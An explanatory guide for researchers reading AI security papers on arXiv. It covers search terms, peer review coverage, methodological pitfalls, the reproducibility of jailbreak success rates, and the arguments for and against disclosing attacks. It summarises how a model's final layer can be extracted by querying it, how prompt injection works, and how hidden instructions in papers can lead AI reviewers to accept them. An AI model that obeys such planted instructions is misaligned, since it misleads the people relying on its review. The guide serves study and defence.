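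For a literature review, it is better to search all of computer science by keyword than to pick categories. arXiv's advanced search has a setting that includes cross-lists, and it is worth leaving on. Without it, a search limited to computer science would miss papers such as *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, whose primary category belongs to statistics. Searching abstracts as well as titles also helps, because authors use different words for the same attack. The landmark jailbreak paper doesn't have "jailbreak" in its title, for example. These alternative terms would find other papers that an obvious title search misses:

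| Subject | Other terms to try | Example from May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | perturbation, evasion, robustness | *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (cs.LG) |
| Poisoning and backdoors | trojan, trigger | *Phantom: General Trigger Attacks on Retrieval Augmented Language Generation* (cs.CR) |
| Model extraction | stealing, imitation, reconstruction | *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (cs.LG) |
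| Jailbreaks | red-teaming, safety, aligned | *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming and safety tuning* (cs.CL) |
| Prompt injection | retrieval, corruption | *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (cs.LG) |

cs.CV is also worth checking for papers on attacks on image models. It was the primary category of six of the 72 papers, and three of those six appeared in neither cs.LG nor cs.CL.

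## How far can a cs.CR paper be relied on, and who relies on them?

AI companies, security bodies and other researchers use AI security papers, and companies have changed their products because of them. Repeating an experiment under the same conditions often reproduces the published attack success rate, but the rate can change completely with a different model. Peer review is only a partial safeguard. One team checked 72 papers from leading conferences and found at least one methodological problem in every paper.

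### Who uses the papers

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered one layer of several OpenAI models just by querying them. OpenAI and Google then changed what their services let customers do, to make the attack harder or more expensive.

Influence on official guidance is harder to prove, but prompt injection provides a rough timeline. According to *AttackEval* (2026), Perez and Ribeiro gave the first formal description of the attack in 2022, and Greshake and colleagues extended it in 2023 to text that a model picks up from outside sources. *SoK* (2026), a study of prompt injection attacks, cites the guidance that followed. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, put prompt injection first in its October 2023 list of risks for language-model applications and first again in its 2026 list. The UK's National Cyber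 Security Centre warned about it in a December 2025 blog post. These dates don't prove that OWASP learned of the attack from the papers, because software developers were also discussing it publicly.

Two US organisations have tried to organise the research. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and the nonprofit MITRE has a catalogue of attackers' known methods. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) says both have helped to standardise terms but only partly cover attacks on systems built around language models. People who protect such systems therefore still need to read the research itself, including preprints.

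### How much of the research has passed peer review

*Large Language Models for Cyber Security* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 127 papers on using language models for security tasks, and 61% of them were arXiv preprints. That figure is now old, and it was never a good measure of the whole field. The review took peer-reviewed papers from only 12 leading conferences and journals but put no such limit on preprints, which inflated the preprint share. Most of the papers dated from 2023, so many may still have been under review. The review also left out attacks on language models, the main subject of AI security.

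*Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) covers attacks and defences, and includes peer-reviewed papers from a much wider range of venues. Only 15 of its 68 papers (22%) were available solely on arXiv. Nine of those 15 were from 2024, the last year covered, which suggests that papers often lack peer review because they are new.

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) excluded preprints from a more recent review, *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, and still found 100 peer-reviewed papers on security agents, which are systems that let a language model use tools over many steps. The last round of screening cut 144 candidates to those 100, for various reasons, so at most 31% of the papers in that round were preprints. The share in the field as a whole may be higher, because several of the databases they searched mainly hold published work.

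Many cs.CR papers later appear at one of four leading security conferences: the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), the USENIX Security Symposium, the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). Three of the prompt injection defences that *SoK* cites did so in 2025: StruQ at USENIX Security, SecAlign at CCS and DataSentinel at IEEE S&P.

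Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues (2026) compared the titles of arXiv papers with those in dblp, a database of computer science publications. They found arXiv matches for 3,289 papers from security conferences, including 555 from USENIX Security and 472 from CCS. The share of papers matched ranged from 26% at PETS, a privacy conference, to 1.7% at CHES, a conference on cryptographic hardware. Much of that gap is probably because cryptographers prefer the Cryptology ePrint Archive.

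The true number is higher, because the team counted only titles that matched exactly, apart from capital letters and punctuation, and authors often rename a paper before it reaches a conference. The percentages also seem to cover decades of papers. The 54 matches from the cryptography conference ASIACRYPT were 3.1% of its papers, which implies a total of about 1,700, far more than it publishes in a few years. Papers from before security researchers commonly used arXiv would lower the average.

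Even a complete count would not show how many cs.CR preprints are later accepted at these conferences, because the matches come from all of arXiv and some authors post their papers only after acceptance.

### What peer review misses

In *Chasing Shadows* (2025), Evertz, Risse and colleagues examined 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 in which language models were essential to the research. All had appeared at one of eight leading conferences: the four security conferences above and four in software engineering. About half studied the security of language models, and the rest used the models for tasks such as finding software flaws. Two members of a 15-person team independently checked each paper for nine pitfalls, then discussed their differences.

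In the table, "affected" includes papers where a pitfall was only partly present or was likely but unproven.

| Pitfall | The problem | Fully present | Affected (at least) | Discussed in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model ambiguity | Readers cannot tell exactly which model the authors used | 53 | 62 | 0 |
| Data leakage | The model may have seen the test data during training | 15 | 47 | 10 |
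| Surrogate fallacy | Authors extend their findings to models they did not test | 14 | 34 | 5 |
| Context truncation | Inputs are too long, so the model sees only part of them | 14 | 24 | 10 |
| Prompt sensitivity | Results may depend on one fixed or poorly chosen prompt | 13 | 23 | 5 |
| Spurious correlations | The model relies on patterns unrelated to the task | 4 | 22 | 2 |
| Data poisoning | Authors train on web data without checking it for tampering | 3 | 20 | 0 |
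| Label inaccuracy | A language model labels the data and nobody checks its labels | 8 | 15 | 9 |
| Model collapse | Authors train on model-written data, which can degrade a model | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Authors discussed only 16% of the pitfalls in their papers. None discussed model ambiguity, the most common pitfall, although it is often the easiest to avoid. Authors can state the model's full version name and the date they used it.

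Those details can greatly affect results. In the first of four case studies, the team tried to make several models reveal a secret key, using 16 kinds of attack and 1,000 attempts per model. The attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time on one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% on another. Quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its parameters less precisely, also mattered for open models. Two copies of CodeLlama from different suppliers, both quantized to four bits, revealed the key in 15% and 58% of attacks. If a paper specifies only "GPT-4", readers can't tell which version was tested, and in a separate test on hateful posts, one version caught 82% of them and another caught only 41%.

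The second case study was about data leakage. The team trained models to spot vulnerable code and added a fifth of the test data to the training data. This raised the models' F1 scores by 0.08 to 0.11. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many flaws a model finds with how often its warnings are right. The team then tested seven existing models for real leakage by giving each one the first halves of 100 functions and 100 descriptions of code changes from a well-known dataset and asking it to complete them. None of the models reproduced any of the missing halves.

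That result is a reason for caution about the 47 papers in the table. In 27 of them, the reviewers had no direct evidence of leakage but judged it likely, for example because the test data had been online before the model's training ended. Leakage may have inflated fewer results than the count suggests, although a model can benefit from data that it cannot recite.

The third case study measured the length of vulnerable functions in three datasets. About half were longer than 512 tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes. Yet eight of the 15 papers on vulnerability detection used at least one model limited to 512 tokens at a time. Such a model may have to classify a function without the line that contains the flaw.

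For the last case study, the team trained ten generations of a small coding model, each on the output of the one before. The generated code became less and less predictable to the original model, a sign that errors were building up. Few people would train a model this way, so the experiment shows that collapse can happen in code, but it doesn't show how much collapse affected the ten papers in the table.

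The counts depend partly on judgement. Agreement between reviewers was moderate, averaging 0.55 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The study had no comparison group of unreviewed preprints, so it can't show how much peer review improves papers. It does show that a paper accepted by a top conference may still omit basic details such as the model's version.

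### Why attack results are hard to compare

Papers on jailbreaks usually report an attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests that the model answers. But authors choose the requests, the target model, the number of attempts allowed and the judge of the answers, which is often another language model. A 90% rate in one paper may therefore represent a weaker attack than a 60% rate in another.

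Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, used AI agents to rebuild 30 published attacks, 22 with the original code and eight from the papers alone. They matched each paper's conditions as closely as they could. The new success rates differed from the published ones by an average of 5.7 percentage points, ranging from 16 points lower to 20 points higher. That is fairly close for experiments with so many variables.

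The average difference, counting increases and decreases, was only 0.26 points, but this overstates the agreement. When a rebuilt attack fell more than 10 points short, the agents could try to improve it. They made no similar correction when an attack did better than the paper reported.

The team then ran all 30 attacks on ten models, with the same requests and the same judge. One attack's success rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model. Six attacks never worked on GPT-5.1, the newest of the ten, but another succeeded 94% of the time. An attack's success rate on one model is therefore a poor guide to its success rate on any other, and a defence that stops a few attacks may fail badly against another.

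The agents reproduced results much better when they had the original code. For five of the attacks, they built one version from the paper alone and another with the code. The attacks' average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. An attack can depend on small details left out of the paper, so failing to reproduce it from the text alone is weak evidence that the original result was wrong.

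### The case for and against publishing attacks

The agents took 28 minutes on average to turn a paper into a working attack. Defenders can use such a system to test their models against new attacks almost immediately, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can use one too. Withholding code makes results harder to check and gives only limited protection when agents can rebuild much of an attack from the text.

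If a company can fix the weakness, researchers can warn it before they publish. arXiv doesn't require this, but Carlini and colleagues did it.

The attack works because the last layer of a language model produces many more numbers than it takes in. It turns *h* internal numbers into *l* scores, one for each token in the model's vocabulary, and *l* is much larger than *h*. If the matrix *W* represents that layer and the columns of *H* hold the internal numbers for many inputs, the scores form the matrix *Q* = *WH*. The rank of *Q*, which is the number of independent directions in it, cannot exceed *h*. With enough scores, the rank stops rising at *h*, which reveals the model's width. Further calculation recovers *W*, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

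Recovering this layer cost less than $20 for two of OpenAI's older models, ada and babbage. The team estimated that it would cost under $2,000 for a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. One layer is a small part of a model, and the team saw no immediate practical use for it. They worried that an attacker could extract exact parameters from a commercial model at all, because later attacks might recover more.

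The team disclosed the attack to every service it knew to be vulnerable and to several others that might be open to variants of it. It got OpenAI's approval before extracting any parameters, confirmed the results with the company and then deleted the data. It chose not to extract the full layer from GPT-3.5 Turbo and, at OpenAI's request, did not publish the model's width. The affected services had defences in place before the paper came out.

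Because of this caution, readers have to take the researchers' and OpenAI's word for the GPT-3.5 Turbo result, and the new defences make the original experiment harder to repeat. The paper's authors included employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and independent researchers may not get the same permission and cooperation.

The team defended publishing by writing that "This vulnerability exists whether or not we report on it". It had good evidence that others could find the weakness, since Finlayson and colleagues had discovered it independently at about the same time. The argument is weaker for an attack that takes rare skill to find, because publication could give attackers a method they would not otherwise have had for years.

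*When Reject Turns into Accept* (2025) is about hidden instructions in scientific papers that can get AI reviewers to change a rejection into an acceptance. No single company can fix this, because a reviewer can give a paper to any chatbot. The researchers released their testing framework, arguing that secrecy was already failing. Pennekamp and colleagues found such instructions in the source files of nine arXiv submissions, in passages that the submitters had disabled but not deleted. This gives the argument some support, since some authors evidently knew the trick already and publishing it revealed less than it might seem.

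Authors can also publish sensitive information by accident. arXiv makes most papers' source files public, and Pennekamp and colleagues examined the files from 2.7 million submissions. In 88% of submissions, they found material that readers of the finished paper would not see, such as the authors' comments to each other, unused files or data about their computers. Most of it was harmless, but the files also contained 265 access tokens for online services. Papers in cs.CR had more hidden material than other computer science papers, so expertise in security did not make authors more careful. Posting a cleaned version doesn't remove this material, because the old version stays public. arXiv would not give the researchers the submitters' email addresses, so they found contact details themselves and wrote to 2,660 authors from 1,141 papers.

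### A checklist for a new paper

- What does the attacker know, control and want? An attack that needs a model's parameters mainly threatens open models, unless the authors show that it also works on closed ones.
- Which exact model did the authors test? Look for the full version name and the date of use and, for an open model, the quantization level. Treat claims about other models as guesses unless the authors tested those too.
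- What is the baseline? A 90% success rate means little if the model answers 85% of the same requests without any attack. For a defence, look for results without it and for its effect on ordinary use.
- Did the authors of a defence use adaptive testing, in which the attacker knows how the defence works and tries to get round it? Defensive distillation stopped earlier attacks but failed completely against Carlini and Wagner's.
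- Can other people run the code? They also need the prompts, the settings and the rules for counting a success. If a language model judged the results, check whether people reviewed a sample of its decisions.
- Has the paper passed peer review since, or has anyone repeated or broken its result? Read the latest version and search by author as well as title, because the published paper may have a new name.
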